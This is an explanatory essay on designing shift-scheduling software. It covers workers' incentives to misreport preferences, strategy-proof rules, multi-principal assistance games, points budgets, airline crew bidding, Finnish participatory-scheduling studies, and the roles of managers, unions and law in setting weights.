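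The pay workers would give up is also a poor way to compare the strength of their preferences when some have more money than others. A cashier who is behind on her rent may be unable to give up even $1 an hour to avoid Sunday shifts, while a student whose parents pay the rent may offer $4. An optimiser that used those figures would give the student Sundays off, even if the cashier needed them more.

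### What past behaviour shows

A system could learn from the shifts people swap, refuse or volunteer for, instead of asking them what they want. A swap is useful evidence because both people chose it. But a worker can only accept swaps that somebody offers, and may give up a good shift because she owes a colleague a favour.

Records of hours worked are much weaker evidence of what workers want. If a cashier worked 20 of the last 26 Sundays, a program might infer that she likes Sundays, when she may be the person least able to refuse. Farkas found that irregular hours depend heavily on the business and don't seem to result mainly from workers' own preferences. A model trained on old rosters could therefore reflect the manager's habits rather than the workers' wishes.

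Preferences also change. The Institute for the Future of Work warns about models that keep using outdated preferences, and asks how systems would keep what workers reveal private. A change in someone's preferences could suggest a pregnancy, an illness or a new religious commitment. Once workers know that the software learns from refusals, they also have a reason to change which shifts they refuse, because someone who accepts a bad shift as a favour this week may be given more of them.

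### When does it pay to misreport?

Even if an employer never punished anyone for an honest answer, workers could still gain by misreporting, because they are competing with each other. The shop's four schedules show how:

| Schedule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| R | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If everyone is honest, Q has the highest total utility, with 20 points. Suppose C reports (0, 0, 8, 10) for P, Q, R and S. The totals become 9, 19, 23 and 20, so R wins, and C's true utility rises from 1 to 4. If she instead reports 10 for S and 0 for everything else, S wins with 20 points against 19 for Q, and her true utility is 5.

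Multiplying the utilities doesn't prevent this. When everyone answers honestly, R has the highest Nash product. If C reports (1, 1, 4, 10), R still scores 224 but S scores 250, so she gets her favourite schedule. She gains one point, while A loses three and B loses two.

The worst-off rule picks S when everyone is honest, which gives C no reason to lie but gives A a strong one. If A reports 0 for everything except Q, then Q has the highest minimum, because every other schedule now appears to leave A with nothing. The rule can therefore favor a worker who only claims to be worst off. In this case, A's true utility rises from 5 to 10 and C's falls from 5 to 1.

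If all three workers give 10 points to their favourite and 0 to the rest, the sum rule picks Q again, by 20 points to 10. C has gained nothing, and the scores no longer show that R was a good compromise, because widespread exaggeration reduces a detailed survey to a vote for favourites.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that such rules are rare when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences about them. Unless they involve chance, these rules either let one person decide or allow only two of the outcomes. In the shop, the manager could let A choose the schedule, or discard two schedules and hold a vote on the others. Adding chance allows little more, such as drawing the name of the person who decides.

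The theorem means that no welfare function will make honest answers the best choice in every case. It doesn't show that people will often lie, or that they will know how. To choose a useful lie, C needs a rough idea of her colleagues' answers, which is easier to get in a team of three than in a hospital.

### Multi-principal assistance games

AI researchers have studied the same problem in a more general form. In an assistance game, a system acts on behalf of a person but doesn't know at first what she wants, so it learns from what she does. If the system serves only her, she benefits from teaching it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to one system serving several people with different payoffs. The system tries to maximise their total payoff, but each person wants to maximise her own, so she may gain by misleading it.

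In the version they analyse, people first act for themselves, and the system watches and then acts for everybody. Each person chooses what to demonstrate so as to maximise

β × (her payoff from the demonstration) + (her payoff from what the system then does)

where β is how much the demonstration matters to her compared with the system's later decision.

Suppose everyone in the shop chooses how many late shifts to work in a trial week, and the software then gives each person the average number every week. A and B choose two. C would like three, but choosing three would make the average only 2⅓, so she has to choose five to get three. A follow-up paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration even against a more sophisticated learning method, so people can't assume manipulation is too difficult.

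But C has to work those five late shifts. Suppose she loses one point a week for every shift above or below three. If she lies, she loses two points in the trial week and gains two-thirds of a point in each week that follows, so she comes out ahead only if the roster lasts more than three weeks. A worker who only has to fill in a form doesn't face this loss when she exaggerates.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that if payoffs are whole numbers no higher than M, and β is greater than M, no rule gives anyone a reason to mislead the system. For a single decision, this is because a lie loses at least one point, multiplied by β, and gains at most M. On the shop's scale of 0 to 10, workers would have to care more than ten times as much about the trial as about the roster that follows, so the software's decision would hardly matter.

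Smaller penalties for lying still help. In a vote by three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that allowed manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the demonstration mattered as much as the result.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that they mostly reveal favourites. A and B would demonstrate Q and C would demonstrate S, so the system would never learn that R suits everyone fairly well. To fix this, Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people only for options they haven't already chosen, which makes them demonstrate their second choice, then their third, and so on. The method's guarantee on total payoff weakens as the number of options grows, and a roster can have an enormous number.

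The model is most useful for explaining why workers' real choices are better evidence of what they want than the forms they fill in. It fits ordinary shops less well, because few cashiers can choose their own shifts, even for a trial week.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment with several human principals as a problem of delegating tasks to an AI agent. It argues that the agent has no values of its own, only the objective function people give it, but that gaps in information can cause misalignment even when that function represents people's true goals. The cashier who ticked every box is an example. An optimiser with perfectly fair weights would still schedule her for Sunday evening. In her case, better sensors or more data wouldn't help, because she is hiding the information on purpose.

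### Letting people choose in order

The simplest way to ensure that workers don't lose by telling the truth is to let them take turns, each choosing a whole week of shifts from those that are left. A worker can't affect what earlier workers have taken, so naming anything but her favourite remaining week can only leave her worse off. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people can have any preferences about the whole roster, and this method assumes that each worker cares only about her own shifts.

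The order can come from a lottery or from seniority. Neither gives workers a reason to lie, because their answers can't change their place in the order. A new lottery each week gives everyone an equal chance, while seniority always puts the same people last. Neither method accounts for how much a shift matters to each worker. A may take Saturday off because she slightly prefers it, even though C has a wedding to attend. If the three workers drew lots to choose one of the shop's four schedules, they would get Q two times out of three and S otherwise, but never R.

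Letting people take turns choosing one shift at a time is more equal, because nobody can take all the best shifts before the others have chosen, but it brings back the incentive to mislead. Suppose A likes Monday best, then Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, while B likes Tuesday best, then Wednesday, Thursday and Monday. If both choose honestly and A goes first, A gets Monday and Wednesday. But if A first takes Tuesday, which B also wants, B takes Wednesday and A can still take Monday on her next turn, so she gets her two favourite days.

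Harvard Business School has used a similar system to allocate courses. The economists Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon found in 2012 that students manipulated it and that the manipulation did real harm, but that students were still better off than if they had taken turns in random order, each choosing all their courses at once. A rule that people sometimes manipulate can therefore be better than one that gives them no reason to lie.

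Benslama's system for physicists, which serves the institution furthest behind its quota, may have the same weakness. A member could rank a popular shift above a favourite that nobody else wants and hope to get both. Benslama doesn't analyse these incentives. The system also encourages people to request more shifts than they will take, since they can decline an offer. The extra requests give the software more options for finding a good allocation, but nobody else can book a shift while someone is deciding whether to accept it.

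### How airlines let crew bid

Many airlines let pilots and cabin crew bid for each month's work. In the traditional system, the airline publishes complete monthly schedules, crew members rank them, and software awards the schedules in order of seniority. In newer preferential bidding systems, each person lists preferences, such as weekends off or no early starts, and the software builds a schedule around those preferences, again usually in order of seniority.

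A senior pilot has little reason to hide what she wants, but a junior one has to consider what more senior colleagues will leave. If she asks only for popular days off, she may get a schedule that meets none of her wishes. Junior crew also often spend long periods on reserve, the airline version of an on-call shift. The software has to keep enough qualified people for the remaining flights, so it may reject even a senior pilot's request.

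Like Toronto's seniority rules for nurses, this arrangement suits people who stay for decades better than it suits retail staff.

### Budgets of points

An employer can also give everyone the same number of points to spend on the shifts or days off they want most. Because the points are limited, workers can't claim that every request is essential.

If A, B and C each divide 100 points among the shop's schedules in proportion to their true utilities, the compromise, R, wins with about 90 points, while Q and S get about 80 each. But C could put all 100 points on S, which would then win with about 138. A points budget limits how much workers can exaggerate in a single decision, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating.

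Budgets work better over many decisions, because points spent on this Saturday aren't available for next month's wedding. Lying then has a downside for the worker, as it does in an assistance game. But workers still have a reason to base their bids on what they expect others to bid. Suppose C values Tuesday off at 60 points and Saturday off at 40, and knows that nobody else wants Tuesday. She can bid 1 point for Tuesday and 99 for Saturday, and she gets both days even if B honestly bids 70 for Saturday. Experienced staff will be better at this than new staff.

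The software could instead set the prices itself and give each person the best set of shifts she can afford, as Budish has proposed for university courses. People in a large group have little to gain from lying, because one person's answers hardly affect the prices, but in a shop with a dozen staff they might affect the prices a lot.

Equal budgets also aren't equally useful to everyone. A father who has to collect his daughter at three every day may spend all his points just to keep the job, while a colleague with no such duties spends hers on long weekends. The employer could treat school pick-up as a hard constraint that costs no points, but then workers have a reason to invent constraints, and checking them means asking workers for proof about their private lives.

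### Charging people for their influence

Economists have a way to make honesty each person's best strategy even with many options, which is to charge her for the harm her answers do to others. Suppose one point of utility is worth $10 to everyone in the shop, and the software picks the schedule with the highest total utility. By misreporting, C can move the choice from Q to R, which gives her three more points but leaves A and B with four fewer in total. She would have to pay $40 for a benefit worth $30, so she does better by telling the truth.

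Few employers could defend charging workers this way. When all three are honest and the rule picks Q, A and B each owe $10, because the rule would have picked R if either had been absent. Low-paid staff would be paying for an ordinary week's schedule, and the assumption that a point is worth $10 to everyone fails if one of them is short of money.

### Making honest answers safe

A strategy-proof rule keeps workers from losing out to each other by being honest, but it doesn't stop a manager from punishing them for their preferences. If a manager can see that C always avoids Saturdays and cuts her hours for it, C should hide that preference. In Benslama's system, only the member, her institution's representative and the coordinators can see her wishes. That would help less in a shop where the coordinator is also the boss.

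A more direct solution is to guarantee people's hours before asking when they want to work. The cashier who ticked every box did it to get 25 hours instead of 15, so a guarantee of 25 would remove her main reason to overstate her availability. The shop would sometimes pay for hours it doesn't need. In a week when it could use her for only 21 hours, the other four would cost it $64.

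## Who should set the weights, and does worker control help?

Suppose a shop can save $25 by giving a cashier a Friday evening shift that she doesn't want. Someone has to choose the penalty that the scheduling algorithm applies to an unwanted evening, and she will get the shift if that penalty is less than $25.

Better measurement doesn't settle what the weights should be. What a worker would pay for a free evening reflects her income as well as her preferences, and the cost of replacing her doesn't include what she puts up with while she stays. Even with a welfare function, someone has to decide how much priority the worst-off get. Evidence can rule out some weights, such as a penalty of zero for a shift that makes people lose an hour of sleep, but a wide range remains.

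This choice is explicit in Benslama's system for physicists. Three weekend shifts earn as many points as four weekday shifts. Each group of scientists chooses its own ratio, and this one isn't based on any measurement of lost sleep or family time.

### Should management decide because it carries the risk?

Employers argue that they should set the weights because they carry the business risk. If the roster costs too much or leaves customers waiting, the firm loses money, and if the firm closes, its workers lose their jobs.

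*Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (2021), a nine-month study in a retirement community, describes why the community published schedules late. It received money for each resident, and the payments stopped on the day a resident died or left. Until someone else moved in, it had to pay the staff it had already scheduled without that money. In mid-April, staff didn't know whether they would be working on 1 May, which made it hard to book a doctor's appointment.

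The risk is real, but publishing schedules late shifts part of it to workers, who are usually less able to bear it. An employer with dozens of residents can expect some rooms to fall empty each year and budget for them. A care assistant can't spread the loss from a missed appointment in the same way.

By this argument, the employer also has a better claim to set the budget than to decide who works when. If four people must work on Sunday and all earn the same wage, the cost is the same whichever four work. But staff aren't fully interchangeable. One team leader in the study avoided putting all her strongest workers on the same weekend, because that would leave a weaker team for the other weekend, and she kept apart people who worked badly together.

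She also noticed things that no form recorded. After learning that a colleague with two small children had worked on her birthday because she didn't dare ask for another day off, the leader started a birthday calendar. The central planner knew the team less well, and once overrode the leader's own request because he thought it would improve the roster. So there is a good case for giving some discretion to managers who know their staff, and a weaker case for giving it to head office.

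### Do workers trust an algorithm more than a manager?

Some workers would rather have a machine than a person assign their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022). For 15 days, a person gave a randomly chosen half of the workers their lists of goods to collect. The other half scanned a bar code and got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. In fact, the same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

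Workers who thought an algorithm was responsible rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, and they picked goods 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. A second experiment with different workers had similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the first experiment included only 50 people, and the gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness at work.

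This makes workers' fairness ratings a less reliable way to judge a scheduling system, since an employer could raise them just by having software apply the same weights a supervisor used. Pick lists are also much alike, so a worker has little reason to want an exception, but a worker being scheduled for shifts may need someone to understand why a particular Thursday matters.

Other research on how people react to AI managers has produced conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews studies in which productivity rose because workers valued an AI's consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased, and others that found negative reactions. It attributes part of the disagreement to the difficulty of simulating AI management in a laboratory.

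### What happened when hospital staff chose their own shifts?

The largest tests of worker control come from Finnish hospitals. Traditionally, a head nurse there drafts a three-week roster, and staff can submit a few requests. With "participatory" software, employees enter the shifts they want into the ward's plan, where they can see how many people each shift needs and who else has chosen it. The head nurse checks and approves the finished roster.

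*The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2020) compared wards that adopted the software with wards that didn't. *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022) followed individual employees instead and got the opposite result.

| | Study of wards | Study of individuals |
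|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014–2017 | 2015–2019 |
| Used the software | 121 wards | 6,143 employees |
| Didn't use it | 117 wards | 10,345 employees |
| Days lost to short absences (1–3 days) | down 7% | up 6% on average, 22% in the third year |
| Number of absences | down 6% | up 4% on average, 20% in the third year |

Both effects are small in absolute terms. The 7 per cent fall is about a quarter of a day per person per year, and the 6 per cent rise is about a fifth of a day. The larger third-year figures come only from people who started using the software in 2017.

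Both results could be right, because the second study included only people who stayed in shift work for all five years. Suppose nine nurses on a ward each take four sick days a year and a tenth takes 14, for an average of five. The tenth leaves, and her replacement takes four. If the other nine now take 4.2 days each, absence among those who stayed has risen by 5 per cent, while the ward's average has fallen by 16 per cent. This could explain the difference between the studies only if the software changed who worked on the wards, for example by attracting healthier recruits. The wards also weren't randomly assigned, so those that adopted the software may have differed in other ways.

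Staff who chose their own shifts worked more weekends and slightly more weeks longer than 48 hours. Turunen and colleagues suspect that these hours gradually harmed the staff's health. That is plausible, but the study's estimate already adjusts for long weeks and weekend work, so it should exclude much of any harm from those hours.

Some employees also used a tool that warned them about unhealthy patterns, such as too little rest between shifts. Their absence rose less on average, and the rise was not statistically significant. But using the tool was voluntary, so they may already have been more careful about their health.

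Participatory scheduling software gave employees more control over their shifts in two studies. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,025 users and non-users over two years. Users were 66 per cent less likely to report little control over their shifts and 30 per cent less likely to sleep six hours or less. Psychological distress, general health and conflict between work and private life didn't clearly change. *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software* (Karhula, Turunen and colleagues, 2020), a study of 677 employees, also found more control and less sleepiness around evening shifts, but more shifts of 12 hours or longer.

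More control doesn't always bring more benefit. Turunen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which some staff could adjust their start times and shift lengths by the quarter-hour, while others chose their working days and picked from a set of fixed shifts. Health and recovery improved more in the group whose control increased less. *Effectiveness of Workplace Interventions for Improving Working Conditions* reports better sleep and recovery overall in a non-randomised self-rostering trial, but workers in one version of the scheme had more conflict between work and family and were less satisfied with their hours.

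So self-scheduling is worth offering because people want a say over their time, but a hospital shouldn't count on it to reduce sick leave.

### Who gets the good shifts?

Self-scheduling can also fail. *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022) describes a group of more than 70 nurses who had to build almost the whole roster themselves. At first they felt more in control, and patient care improved. After a while, some shifts lacked proper cover and the nurses stopped working out conflicts together. The head nurse eventually went back to the old method.

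A system can cover every shift and still favour people who book quickly or have seniority. Finnish wards can limit both advantages with rules on who chooses first and how many nights and weekends each person must take.

People who don't ask for time off are harder to protect. In the retirement community, staff could request time off for anything important without giving a reason, and the computer scheduled the rest. One person made 26 requests in nine months, while five made none. A woman who saw her partner only every second weekend made one. She didn't think her colleagues would mind if she made more, but said she was too proud to ask for time off to visit a Christmas market.

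An optimiser that counts only requests would give almost no weight to keeping her weekends free. Both team leaders had to encourage people to ask for more. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* complicates the economists' assumption that workers will exaggerate what they want, since some workers in a close team understate it.

### Can colleagues settle conflicts themselves?

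When two people want the same day off, they may find a solution that the software can't. One of them can move dinner with a friend to Thursday, or arrive at a party an hour late if a colleague covers the end of her shift.

In a 2020 study, Uhde and colleagues asked 51 healthcare workers to rate imaginary conflicts of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave decisions an average fairness score of 4.84 when the two colleagues decided together and 4.33 when the system decided. That gap is about as large as its margin of error. The reason for a decision mattered at least as much. Decisions based on need scored 5.06, those that evened out free time 4.57, and those that rewarded past effort 4.11.

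The difference was clearer in a 2022 experiment by Uhde and colleagues, where 94 healthcare workers considered four scenarios and rated negotiation 4.92 for fairness and an automatic decision 4.07. They also expected negotiation to be better for team spirit, but it didn't improve their mood overall.

Negotiation helped most when the team could bring in someone from another ward (4.85 against 3.59) or apply a rule they already had, such as giving whoever works at Christmas the New Year off (5.51 against 4.15). When no good solution was likely, the scores were almost the same (4.49 and 4.44). People seem to value negotiation mainly because it can lead to a solution where nobody loses. The scenarios didn't include who got the day off, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same people would keep giving way.

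There is reason to think they would. A young nurse interviewed for the 2020 study recalled colleagues telling her that she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations. If the team prioritizes need, people without children or an obvious illness can end up on call for everybody else. Another nurse said colleagues were more willing to swap with someone they knew outside work.

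Swaps can undo a fair roster. Suppose two workers, A and B, are each assigned two Saturday nights a month. A asks B to take both of hers, and B agrees because she is new and wants A's goodwill. The published roster still shows two Saturday nights each, but B works four. A swapping app like Gap's makes such trades easier, and a manager who looks only at the original roster won't notice them.

The simplest safeguard is to measure fairness after the swaps. Benslama's system compares each institution's share of nights, weekends and holidays with its share of the total work, which makes it easy to spot an institution that is responsible for 5 per cent of the work but does 20 per cent of the weekends. An employer could do the same for individuals, then ask C privately whether she wanted the extra nights.

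### Would elected representatives do better?

A union or works council can make requests that would be risky for one worker to make alone. It can also see patterns across the whole staff. If it can withhold its agreement, the employer has to offer something in return.

But representatives depend on majority support. If the shop's three workers voted between schedules Q and R, A and B would choose Q, even though it leaves C with 1 point instead of 4. A representative who wanted to be re-elected might negotiate for the same result. Long-serving members may also defend seniority rules that disadvantage temporary staff who can't vote.

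People who speak for workers can also misjudge what workers want. Hsieh and colleagues held eight workshops with a total of eight gig workers, seven regulators or worker advocates, and five platform employees. Each workshop included only one of these groups, so workers wouldn't have to speak in front of a possible employer. Participants ranked solutions to five invented cases. One was about Renee, a driver who loses income whenever her two-year-old is ill.

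Childcare run by the platform was the most popular solution in Renee's case, and people in all three groups supported it. They disagreed about much else:

- Most participants thought platforms should pay for benefits, but platform employees objected to the cost and the legal liability. One estimated that a single new feature could cost $650,000.
- Regulators and advocates encouraged workers to strike. The workers strongly resisted, and weren't comfortable pooling their savings to make a strike affordable.
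- Workers wanted platforms to adapt to each person's situation. Regulators disliked special treatment for particular groups, and one asked whether help for single mothers would extend to single fathers or people caring for elderly relatives.
- Regulators worried that dashboard cameras would invade drivers' privacy, while a worker worried that the cameras might fail to record an attack.

The groups never met to bargain, and eight workers can't represent a whole industry. The cases also covered gig work in general, not the weights in a dispatch system. But the argument over special treatment is about a weight, because a scheduler has to give a parent's free evening either the same weight as everyone else's or a higher one.

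Collective agreements can set limits without settling who should set the weights. Those covering the Finnish hospital staff didn't allow rosters with planned overtime, and each person's hours had to average out every three weeks. A nurse who chose a 50-hour week therefore had to work less in the other two. These terms applied whatever software a hospital used. Each ward then agreed its own rules for the software, including the minimum number of night shifts and whether people had to choose nights before days. This lets a ward of 30 people decide what suits it, while the wider agreement stops them from bargaining away their rest under pressure.

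### What should the law settle?

Legislators can better protect workers who have no union and can't afford to refuse a shift. A legal minimum for rest also applies to competing firms, so a shop that gives its staff enough doesn't lose business to one that gives less.

Since 2020, Finnish law has guaranteed people with irregular shifts at least 11 uninterrupted hours of rest in the 24 hours after each shift begins. The University of Jyväskylä's *The harmful aspects of shift work can be prevented through shift planning* (2025) reports that sickness absence was 13 per cent lower in hospital units that had to change their schedules than in those that didn't. The law took effect just before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have affected some units more than others, but the result fits the evidence that short breaks between shifts harm sleep.

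But a legislature can't sensibly decide what every evening is worth. It doesn't know which nurse has a choir rehearsal on Wednesdays, and a rule that helps most people can annoy others, as happened with the Norwegian nurses who preferred short rests and longer breaks. Laws are also slow to change, while a ward can revise its rules for the next roster.

The law should set minimum standards for things like rest, and the employer should set the budget. Within those limits, the employer and the workers' representatives can negotiate the weights, and individuals can choose their shifts. The head nurse or shop manager still needs the final say when a shift has no cover, but should have to record why she used that power.

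### When workers have a voice but no power

Workers who can't change a system often find ways around it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* draws on two years of fieldwork and 16 interviews with Amazon warehouse workers to describe the "tricks" they use to cope with software that tracks their labour. It compares these tricks to a game that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in an aeronautics factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. Winning made dull work more satisfying and gave them a sense of control, but it also increased the company's output.

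A manager who sees people meeting their targets may therefore wrongly conclude that they accept how the system treats them. Tricks can also distort the records an optimiser relies on, as happened when the cashier ticked every box on her availability form. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that giving workers more influence would reduce the tricks. Burawoy's workers kept playing the game partly because they enjoyed it.

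Consultation adds little if the employer can ignore the answer. Suppose the shop wants to cut the penalty for a late cancellation from $30 to $10. If it only has to consult, as platforms in the EU do, it can hear every objection and still make the change. If the old figure stands until both sides agree on a new one, the workers' representatives can ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed free weekend each month. But this veto can also block a change that the shop needs to survive or that most of its staff would welcome, so the agreement should name an arbitrator and set a deadline for resolving disputes.
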